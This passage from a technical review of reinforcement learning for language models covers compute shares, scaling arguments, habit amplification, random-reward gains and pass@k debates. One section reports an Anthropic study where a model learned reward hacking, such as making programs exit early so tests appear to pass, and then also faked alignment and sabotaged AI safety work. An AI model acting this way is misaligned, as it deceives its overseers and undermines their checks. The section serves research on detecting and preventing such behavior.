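| Olmo 3, larger model | 113,000 | 8% | only the 21-day extension |
| CantoneseLLM v2 | 1,697 | 84% | the main reinforcement learning stage |

The Cantonese project's 84% is high because its developers started from models that someone else had pre-trained, and their remaining stages took only 327 hours. It does not mean that they favored reinforcement learning over pre-training. DeepSeek-V3's 0.2% understates the role of reinforcement learning, because the model learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and the total leaves out the compute used to train R1.

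Reinforcement learning's share of compute can also be much higher when measured in processor-hours than in arithmetic operations, which Shen and colleagues count. This is because generating text uses processors less efficiently than training on it, since the model has to produce tokens one at a time. In the larger Cantonese model's main stage, generation took about 87% of the time, and a few very long answers delayed each update. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) also finds that generation accounts for most of the time and energy used in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

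The totals also omit about 4.9 million hours on older processors, which the Olmo team used to generate data for SFT and preference tuning and to remove questions that were too easy for reinforcement learning. Counting this work as pre-training, reinforcement learning or neither is partly an accounting choice.

Even less is public about the largest commercial models. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. It is therefore an upper limit on each of those models' total compute, and doesn't show how that compute was divided between pre-training and reinforcement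 learning.

### The argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that developers would soon be unable to afford much more progress from reinforcement learning (RL). He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME problems, 100 times as much RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much compute when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the first rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A chart for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

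Such increases added little to total training compute while reinforcement learning was a small part of it. A tenfold increase raises the total by about 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, but multiplies it by 5.5 if the two start out equal. Ord also estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more pre-training would take a million times more reinforcement learning, though he calls this an educated guess.

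Ord links the poor returns to how little information a reward carries. A 0/1 reward provides at most one bit for an entire rollout, which may be thousands of tokens long, whereas pre-training compares the model's prediction with the actual text at every token. He estimates that pre-training provides more than 10,000 times as much information for the same compute. But a bit about whether a solution works may be more useful for solving problems than a bit about the wording of a web page, so this ratio does not measure the difference in how much the model learns.

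Reinforcement learning can deserve a substantial share of the budget even when large increases in it bring poor returns. If, as Ord estimates, a 100-fold increase in pre-training is worth a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning, then a tenfold increase in pre-training adds three times as many points as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The example at the start of this section used the same ratio, and the best share for reinforcement learning was 25%. The agreement with the chess results may be a coincidence, and the formula ignores the cost of using the model and the way the stages affect each other.

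Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer answers are often a more efficient way to improve results than more reinforcement learning. It objects that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts with little detail, and that better algorithms can change them. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Under the simple formula, doubling the slope in Ord's estimate would raise the best share of compute for reinforcement learning from 25% to 40%.

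Epoch AI also expects the cost of long answers to fall. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 but 5 million with one from December. The cost fell by less, about threefold, because each of the newer model's tokens was more expensive.

Progress since then fits this reply better than Ord's forecast. Ord put the pre-training compute of the models he studied at about 10²⁵ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than ten times that for all their training. So they improved without a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and better methods must explain much of the improvement. These results don't show how well a fixed method scales, which Ord tried to measure.

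### Reinforcement learning during pre-training

Pre-training and reinforcement learning don't have to be separate stages with compute split between them. Some researchers have applied reinforcement learning to ordinary text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong et al., 2025) treats the next token as a question with a known answer. The model writes out some reasoning, predicts the token, and gets a reward if the prediction matches the text. Any document can then supply questions, but the model may have to write a long passage to learn from a single token.

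Dong and colleagues tested this on mathematical text, focusing on tokens hard to predict. Their model became better at predicting these tokens and scored higher after further reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. But they started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment did not replace the usual pre-training.

*RLP* (2025), by Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues at Nvidia, rewards the model's reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the actual next token, so the reward does not depend on an exact match. If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Even slightly helpful reasoning therefore gets a positive reward, which avoids the problem of groups in which every answer scores zero.

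Applied to a 12-billion-parameter model late in pre-training, RLP raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 42.8% to 61.3%. A comparison on a smaller model is a fairer test of how to divide compute, because ordinary next-token training received about 35 times as much text to match the compute RLP used for reasoning. Next-token training still scored lower. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* proposes a similar stage between pre-training and the usual later training, and identifies unnecessarily long reasoning as one of the main sources of waste. The models in the RLP experiments had already been through extensive next-token training, so it is still unknown how early in training such a reward becomes worth the compute it uses.

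## Which of the base model's habits are amplified?

Rewarding only the final answer still affects the rest of the solution. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training also reinforces whatever tends to accompany correct answers, such as writing Python code or double-checking.

### One format drives out the others

Developers rarely publish what a model's pre-training text contained, so it is hard to trace a habit to its origin. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training their own models on open collections of mathematical text. They mixed in up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that all have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the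 models on GSM8K problems with a 0/1 reward, mostly using PPO, and counted how often each format appeared in the answers.

| Parameters | Solved problems in pre-training | Formats before reinforcement learning | Formats after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% tagged code, 28% functions | mostly functions |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | about the same | almost all tagged code |
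| 150 million | all three sets | a mixture | all functions |
| 1 billion | all three sets | a mixture, with prose the rarest | mostly prose |

When the smaller model was pre-trained on all three sets, it switched to functions within its first pass through the questions. Most of the accuracy gain came in the same period, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end.

A calculation shows why one format tends to become dominant. Suppose the model first picks a format and then solves the problem with an accuracy that depends on that format. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, a format's average advantage is its accuracy minus the overall success rate. The push on the format's logit is this advantage multiplied by its share of the answers. Take the shares of 62% for tagged code and 28% for functions, and suppose that tagged code is right 20% of the time, functions 40%, and the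 remaining answers 10%. The overall success rate is then 24.6%. Functions get a push of 0.28 × (0.40 − 0.246) = +0.043, and tagged code gets 0.62 × (0.20 − 0.246) = −0.029. Functions gain share despite being less common, because their accuracy is above average. As they spread, the average rises, which lowers the other formats' advantages further.

Most runs ended as this calculation predicts, with the format that had been most accurate after pre-training, but two results do not fit. After eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the small model settled on tagged code even though functions had been more accurate. Its accuracy fell near the end of training and finished lower than with four passes. The larger model settled on prose, although prose was its rarest format and functions were more accurate at the start.

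The calculation treats each format's accuracy as fixed, but training also improves the model's accuracy within a format. A format that starts behind can win if the model gets better at it faster. This may have happened in the larger model, which Zhao and colleagues suggest had more capacity to solve problems in prose. The starting shares and accuracies are therefore not enough to predict which format will win.

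A KL penalty preserved some variety. With a weight of 0.001 or no penalty, the small models converged on a single format. With a weight of 0.01, the models trained with PPO still gave some answers in prose. Their pass@1 was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and their pass@64 no longer fell. The models trained with GRPO still converged on functions at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their GRPO program applies the penalty in a different place. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the penalty and may contribute to the difference.

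Training even made a model pre-trained only on TinyGSM use one style of quotation mark where it had mixed two, though this cannot affect whether an answer is correct. The gains also went beyond style. After training on GSM8K, the larger model with all three formats improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder problems of MATH-500, which it had not practiced on. Another language model classified most of the errors that training had corrected as misread questions or faulty logic.

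### A different strategy for each type of question

GSM8K questions are all fairly similar, so one format can be best for nearly all of them. The arithmetic puzzles of Krishnamurthy and colleagues are more varied. Some require finding the result of a list of operations, which suits forward reasoning, where the model applies the operations in order. Others require finding the starting number, which suits backward reasoning, where the model undoes the operations one by one.

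The researchers fine-tuned one version of their model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of both. They then trained each version with GRPO on puzzles of six to nine steps. The table gives pass@1 on new puzzles of that length, before and after GRPO.

| Strategies in fine-tuning | Result unknown | Starting number unknown | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1 → 99.3% | 10.7 → 11.0% | 57.0 → 58.3% |
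| Backward | 11.9 → 11.6% | 38.9 → 96.0% | 24.5 → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1% | 27.1 → 94.1% | 47.0 → 95.7% |

Within about 40 updates, the model with both strategies had learned to match its strategy to the type of puzzle. Since GRPO compares only rollouts for the same question, backward reasoning gets a positive average advantage on one type and a negative one on the other. The models with a single strategy could not switch, and stayed near 11% on the type their strategy did not suit.

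Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this process strategy selection, and regard amplification as a side effect of it. When they trained the model on sets in which 75% or 90% of the puzzles suited forward reasoning, forward solutions rose to the same share of its answers. The model had learned where to use forward reasoning, though a count of strategies alone could suggest that training favored it in general.

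They also describe selection as the largest source of improvement, but the table suggests that practice within a strategy mattered about as much. If the model with both strategies had always chosen the right one, but had solved the puzzles only as well as the single-strategy models did before GRPO, it would have scored about 70%. That is roughly halfway between its actual scores of 47.0% before GRPO and 95.7% after. This estimate assumes that learning two strategies did not make the model worse at either.

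### Checking and backtracking

Habits in the base model can also explain why two models with similar starting scores respond differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown, using PPO with four rollouts per question. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

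Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked intermediate results, backtracked (dropped a failing approach and tried another), set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference in improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama improved during reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had.

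Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the same habits. Examples filled with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. A plausible explanation is that backtracking gives a rollout several chances to reach the target, so once the habit is present, reinforcement learning can reward and strengthen it.

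When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards rarer. But setting subgoals and working backwards each persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking. As with solution formats, whether a habit becomes more common depends partly on the alternatives.

The habits can also come from text unrelated to the game. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits and others that mostly lacked them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, reasoning and answers, giving 8.3 million tokens of each. Llama matched Qwen's performance in reinforcement learning after further pre-training on the first set, but improved little after the second. The comparison is well controlled because the sets shared the same size, layout and rewriting model, though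 it covers only one game and one small model.

Counts of a model's habits can be misleading because habits are easiest to count when the model puts them into words. Early in training, Qwen commented on its attempts, for example that a product was too high. Later it still checked its work, but without comment, trying one combination after another until it found the answer.

### Gains from random rewards

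If habits spread because they accompany correct answers, a reward unrelated to correctness should not favor the useful ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by giving each rollout a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, from a starting score of 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding a particular wrong answer to each question raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with such uninformative rewards.

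Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for a little under half of the gain. Other changes, such as less repetition, may explain some of the rest.

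Direct tests support the idea that using code affects a model's score. Starting each of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points without further training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate without code (61.5%) than with it (39.9%). Training with informative rewards made it use less code. Switching from code to prose accounted for 94% of its improvement, averaged over the rewards that changed its strategy.

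### Competing explanations

It is harder to explain how a random reward can favor any habit. The average advantage of every answer is zero, so the updates that raise and lower its probability should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. With the usual limits, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise freely, but the downward push stops at 0.72. Random updates would then slightly favor tokens that are already likely. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, although results varied widely between runs. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but a February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

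Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found nearly the opposite. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because random pushes largely cancel over many updates. A steady push one-seventeenth as large would have the same total effect after about 300 updates, the length of Shao and colleagues' main runs. The improvements without clipping are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation, though the wide variation between runs could account for some of the disagreement.

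Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. In their experiments without clipping, the score of a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, then collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model did not make similar gains.

Their theory explains why strong models train more smoothly, but not why their accuracy rises. It measures how much of the reward signal for correct answers is lost when rewards are random. If c of the G rollouts are correct, the average loss is c(G − c)/G, which equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given. With 12 correct answers out of 16, both the loss and the whole signal are 3. A strong model loses less than one that is right half the time, but only because it had less signal to lose. A weak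 model with 4 correct answers out of 16 also loses 3.

Another possibility is that random rewards strengthen memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, the presence of test problems in the pre-training text. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it needs to show.

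Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the explanation because the fine-tuned Llama model also improved, while the smaller Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, did not. This shows that contamination is not enough to produce the gains, but they may still depend on it, since the models behind the fine-tuned Llama had also been exposed to some of the test problems.

Some of the improvement may also come from a starting score that was too low. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats its base model when the base model gets a few solved examples in its prompt.

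These explanations can all be partly right, since each describes a way to bring out something the model could already do. Whichever matters most, the practical advice for developers is the same. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with random rewards as a control. A method that improves Qwen's score by 20 points may have added little if random rewards do the same.

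### Narrow and broad sets of questions

Clay and colleagues suggest that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions and, separately, on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With the narrow mathematics set, the model improved on two mathematics tests and its entropy stayed low. With the broader WildChat set, its entropy jumped immediately, and it then improved only slightly on one test and got worse on the other.

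OLMo 3 did not benefit from either kind of set. A fine-tuned version became much worse at mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions after about 400 updates on 10,000 mixed prompts. Training on 100 mathematics questions instead lowered its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, while the other two scores fell by only 2 to 3 points. Clay and colleagues conclude that a narrow set strengthens the answers a model is already likely to give, which helps if those answers are mostly right, while a broad set makes the model forget what it has learned.

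The experiment shows that the choice of questions matters, but it does not isolate the effect of breadth. The narrow sets were also a hundred times smaller, so the models trained on each question far more often. A fairer test would compare 10,000 mathematics questions with 10,000 mixed ones.

The GSM8K result also conflicts with the proposed explanation. When a model scores 86%, its likely answers are mostly correct, so strengthening them should have preserved that score. Perhaps random rewards strengthened whichever answers happened to receive them, right or wrong, and repeating the same 100 questions made the damage worse.

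### When the habit is cheating

Reinforcement learning can also amplify unwanted behavior if the checker rewards it. One example is reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the intended task, such as by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers further trained a pre-trained model on text that included made-up documents describing such hacks. They then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's own training, choosing ones they knew the hacks would work on.

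The model learned to hack, much as the earlier experiments suggest. The documents made the hacks familiar enough to appear in rollouts, as the examples of backtracking did for Llama, and the reward then made them more frequent. Unlike the mathematical habits, which spread because they helped produce correct answers or at least accompanied them, the hacks spread because the checker accepted them in place of correct answers. Preventing the hacks therefore removes the cause of the problem, and this was one of the remedies that worked.

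Along with the hacking, the model showed behavior that the tasks had never rewarded. It sometimes cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage work on AI safety. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so reinforcing cheating made the others more likely. Counting what appears in rewarded rollouts cannot explain this spread to other behavior.

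A further experiment supports this explanation. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. The reward was the same, so the meaning of the hack in context apparently made the difference. The results of the mathematics experiments can all be explained without considering what a behavior means in context.

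The researchers supplied the documents and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. The problems can also be hard to find afterwards. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Developers can find an amplified solution format by reading the rewarded rollouts, but to find side effects like these, they also have to test the model on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

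## Does reinforcement learning add solutions or only favour existing ones?

The habits that reinforcement learning amplifies already appear in the base model's answers, but researchers disagree about whether the solutions do too. Some hold that training only makes the model more reliable at finding solutions the base model could find given many attempts. Others hold that the model learns to solve problems the base model could not. They disagree partly because a "new" solution can mean three different things.

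### What counts as a new solution

In the strictest sense, a solution is new only if the base model gives it a probability of zero. This almost never happens, because the formula that converts raw scores into probabilities makes every token's probability positive. Yue and colleagues accept that even drawing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Saying that a solution "already exists" in the base model therefore means little without specifying how many attempts the model gets.

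Sampling settings can, however, reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Yue et al. and Yang both tested models at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, so the program picked only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that covered 95% of the probability. In the earlier example, "car" has a probability of 9.9% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6 this falls to 3.4%, while "cat" and "ball" together reach 96.6%, so the program never picks "car". Both teams trained models at temperature 1, where "car" is still available. Training can therefore reward an answer that the base model could never produce when tested at these settings.

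In a weaker sense, a solution is new if the base model produces it too rarely for anyone to sample it. Whether a solution is new in this sense depends on the number of attempts allowed, and small tests cannot settle it. Yang gives the example of success rates of 0.001 and 0.00001. In 256 attempts, both will usually produce no successes. In 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% at the first rate and only 4% at the second.

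Reinforcement learning adds a solution only in the weakest sense when the base model can already produce it easily but usually gives another answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5%. Training therefore made correct answers more likely on problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

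### The case that training narrows a model

Yue and colleagues tested whether trained models solve problems that their starting models cannot in a realistic number of attempts. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The six tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested two models trained on programming and one trained on geometry problems with images.

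The trained models led at pass@1, but their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Models trained with stronger methods, including DAPO, led by up to 30 points on AIME 2024 at low k but lost that lead as k increased.

The lists of solved problems also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly favours existing solutions. The seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

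The researchers also followed one model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentages solved.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
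| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the decline came late, when the model was improving mainly on the problems it trained on. With 128 questions per update, it had gone through the training set about 29 times by the end, so some of the decline may reflect too much repetition of a small set. In a comparison of six algorithms on the same problems, pass@256 on the new ones ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the algorithms scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

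Less random sampling explains only part of the losses. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower than the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues calculated the perplexity of answers to two AIME problems. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is, per token, under a given model. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own most typical answers. The researchers conclude that the base model could readily have written these answers without reinforcement learning.

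This argument has a gap, because perplexity averages over tokens and barely changes when a single decisive step is very unlikely. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million instead of 1, the whole answer is a million times less likely, but its perplexity is only 1.4% higher. The counts of solved problems are stronger evidence.

Yue and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps reinforcement learning find correct answers but also limits which ones it can find. Answers unlike those the base model usually produces tend to fail, so reinforcement learning makes them even rarer. By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested. Those solutions came from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning used only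 the model's own attempts.

### Short training and lucky guesses

ProRL argues in reply that earlier training runs were too short. By Yang's summary, its position is that long training on varied subjects expands what a model can solve. Its run lasted about 3,000 updates, compared with 450 in the run above. Some results described earlier also support expansion, such as the rise in pass@32 when reinforcement learning starts directly from a pre-training checkpoint, and the growing lead at large k on nested string operations. But in Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 kept falling as training went on, so it isn't clear that more updates alone would have helped.

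Another objection is that guessing can raise pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that gives many different wrong answers benefits from this more than one that keeps repeating the same answer. Yang reports that Dragoi and colleagues warn that guessing sets an artificial minimum for pass@k at large k, and that Wen and colleagues propose counting an attempt only if its reasoning is valid.

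Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning on 23. For AIME, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without working. On the remaining 18, the curves looked much as before. The base model had valid reasoning on five of the six hardest problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six.

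Guessing therefore cannot explain most of the rare successes on GSM8K, while the AIME numbers are too small to conclude much from. The programming results are better evidence, because the curves crossed there too and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test. Neither check shows how much of the 9-point gap on Minerva came from guessing.

### Is the crossover statistically real?

Both sides of the dispute accepted that the curves cross. Yang asked whether the crossings were larger than chance would produce. Values of pass@k for neighboring k come from the same sampled answers, so one unlucky batch can lower a whole stretch of a curve. Yang therefore subtracted the starting model's pass@k from the trained model's on the same questions and calculated a 95% confidence band for the entire curve of differences. A crossover counts as supported only if the band is entirely above zero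 at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

Yang first tested nine public models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Six of the curves crossed visibly, including those of all four models that Yue and colleagues had used as their main examples. Only the model trained from Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion, and its band fell below zero from k = 114 by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Testing several models makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, and once Yang corrected for this, none passed.

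This does not rule out the losses. Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 questions and 256 attempts at each would have only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as ProRL's appeared to be. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 8,000 questions. Adding questions helps much more than adding attempts. With about a million sampled answers in total, a test would have an 88% chance of detecting the apparent loss of another model, DeepScaleR, if the answers were spread over 4,000 questions, but only a 49% chance if they were spread over 1,000.

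The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossover, because an answer that is cut off before its final result counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Token limit | Cut-off answers, starting model | Cut-off answers, trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Difference at the largest k (points) | Crossover |
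|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible but unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | supported |

DeepScaleR's lead at the shortest token limit shrank by more than half when both models had room to finish their answers. A tight limit can also lower the trained model's score. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL hit the limit more often than their starting model and scored lower at every k up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, the evidence did not support a loss for either model. Cut-off answers probably do not explain the crossings that Yue and colleagues found with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, because these models hit the limit in at most 2% of answers in Yang's tests.

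### A cleaner test on 1,060 problems

Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set, allowed 32,768 tokens per answer and sampled 128 answers per problem. The four trained models all started from models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so this test does not measure gains over a base model. Yang reports the net change in problems solved and the number that only the starting model solved. Adding the two gives the number that only the trained model solved.

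| Trained model | Parameters | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Solved only by the starting model | Solved only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

The data supported a crossover for both smaller models, with the first loss between about 10 and 60 attempts. The data did not establish a loss for either larger model, although small losses, or losses beyond 128 attempts, remain possible. The larger models were also trained differently, so size may not explain the difference.

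In mathematics, ProRL's long training produced the largest gain in pass@1, but pass@k still fell at large k. This counts against the argument made by ProRL's developers, though it may still hold for other subjects.

Every model in the table also solved some problems that its starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. These solutions could be new in the sense that the starting model produces them too rarely to sample, but a model with a success rate as high as 2.3% could also fail 128 times in a row. Some of these gains are probably luck, as are some of the losses.

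### Equal starts and unequal ends

Questions that a model solves equally often before reinforcement learning can have very different success rates afterwards. The two AIME problems described earlier started out equal. When Yang split ProRL's attempts at each problem into two halves of 64, ProRL had solved one problem 53 and 52 times and the other never, so the difference comes from the problems and not from sampling noise. All 20 datasets that Yang analyzed showed such differences between questions with equal starting rates. This contradicts a common account of sharpening, in which training follows a fixed rule that makes easy questions easier and hard questions harder. Under such a rule, two questions with the same starting rate should end with the same rate.

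This spread lowers pass@k even when the average success rate rises. Suppose two questions both start at 1%, and training raises one to 10% and lowers the other to 0.01%:

| | Question A | Question B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training, with unequal rates | 10% | 0.01% | 5.005% | 51% |
| After training, if the rates were equal | 5.005% | 5.005% | 5.005% | over 99.9% |

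Pass@1 rises fivefold, but from k = 70 onwards the trained model has a lower pass@k than the base model. At k = 256, the base model was already almost certain to solve question A, so the improvement there adds very little, while the decline on question B removes nearly half of the total. In general, a question with success rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises steeply at low p and then flattens. For any k above 1, a model whose success rate varies between questions therefore has a lower pass@k than one with the same average success rate on every question.

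To measure how much this matters in real models, Yang estimated the full spread of outcomes at each starting rate, then replaced each spread with its average. This removed ProRL's crossover and moved DeepScaleR's from k = 23 to k = 51. The average success rate rose at nearly every level of difficulty, so training did not make hard problems harder in general.

Reinforcement learning can raise the average success rate on hard problems without improving most of them. The starting model solved 27 of the 1,060 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL improved on 11 of these, never solved 12, and solved the other four once. DeepScaleR improved on 11 and never solved 16. On the problems that either model still solved, the typical success rate was seven times as high as before.

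### Locked on a wrong answer

Yang calls a problem "locked" if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. In the models that crossed over, about 2% to 3% of the problems were locked. Removing them changes the differences at k = 128 on the 1,060 problems from about −2 points to about +1. A reversal is bound to happen at the largest k, because removing every loss leaves only the gains, so the useful finding is how few problems are involved.

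Some locked problems went unsolved by chance and did not become harder, but chance cannot account for all of them. If a problem's success rate stayed at 1 in 128, another 128 attempts would all fail 37% of the time. ProRL's miss rate on problems that the starting model had solved once was not far above that, at 44%. But DeepScaleR never solved about a fifth of the 26 problems that the starting model had solved five to eight times, and it would have missed fewer than 1% of them if success rates had not changed. In the earlier test with 16,000 tokens, 13 of ProRL's 22 locked problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

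Over 99% of the trained models' answers to these problems were complete, so the models had not run out of space. They repeated the same wrong answers. On a typical locked problem, a single wrong answer made up more than half of DeepScaleR's answers, compared with about a third on similarly hard problems it still solved. When the starting model's most common answer was also wrong, it was the same wrong answer about half the time.

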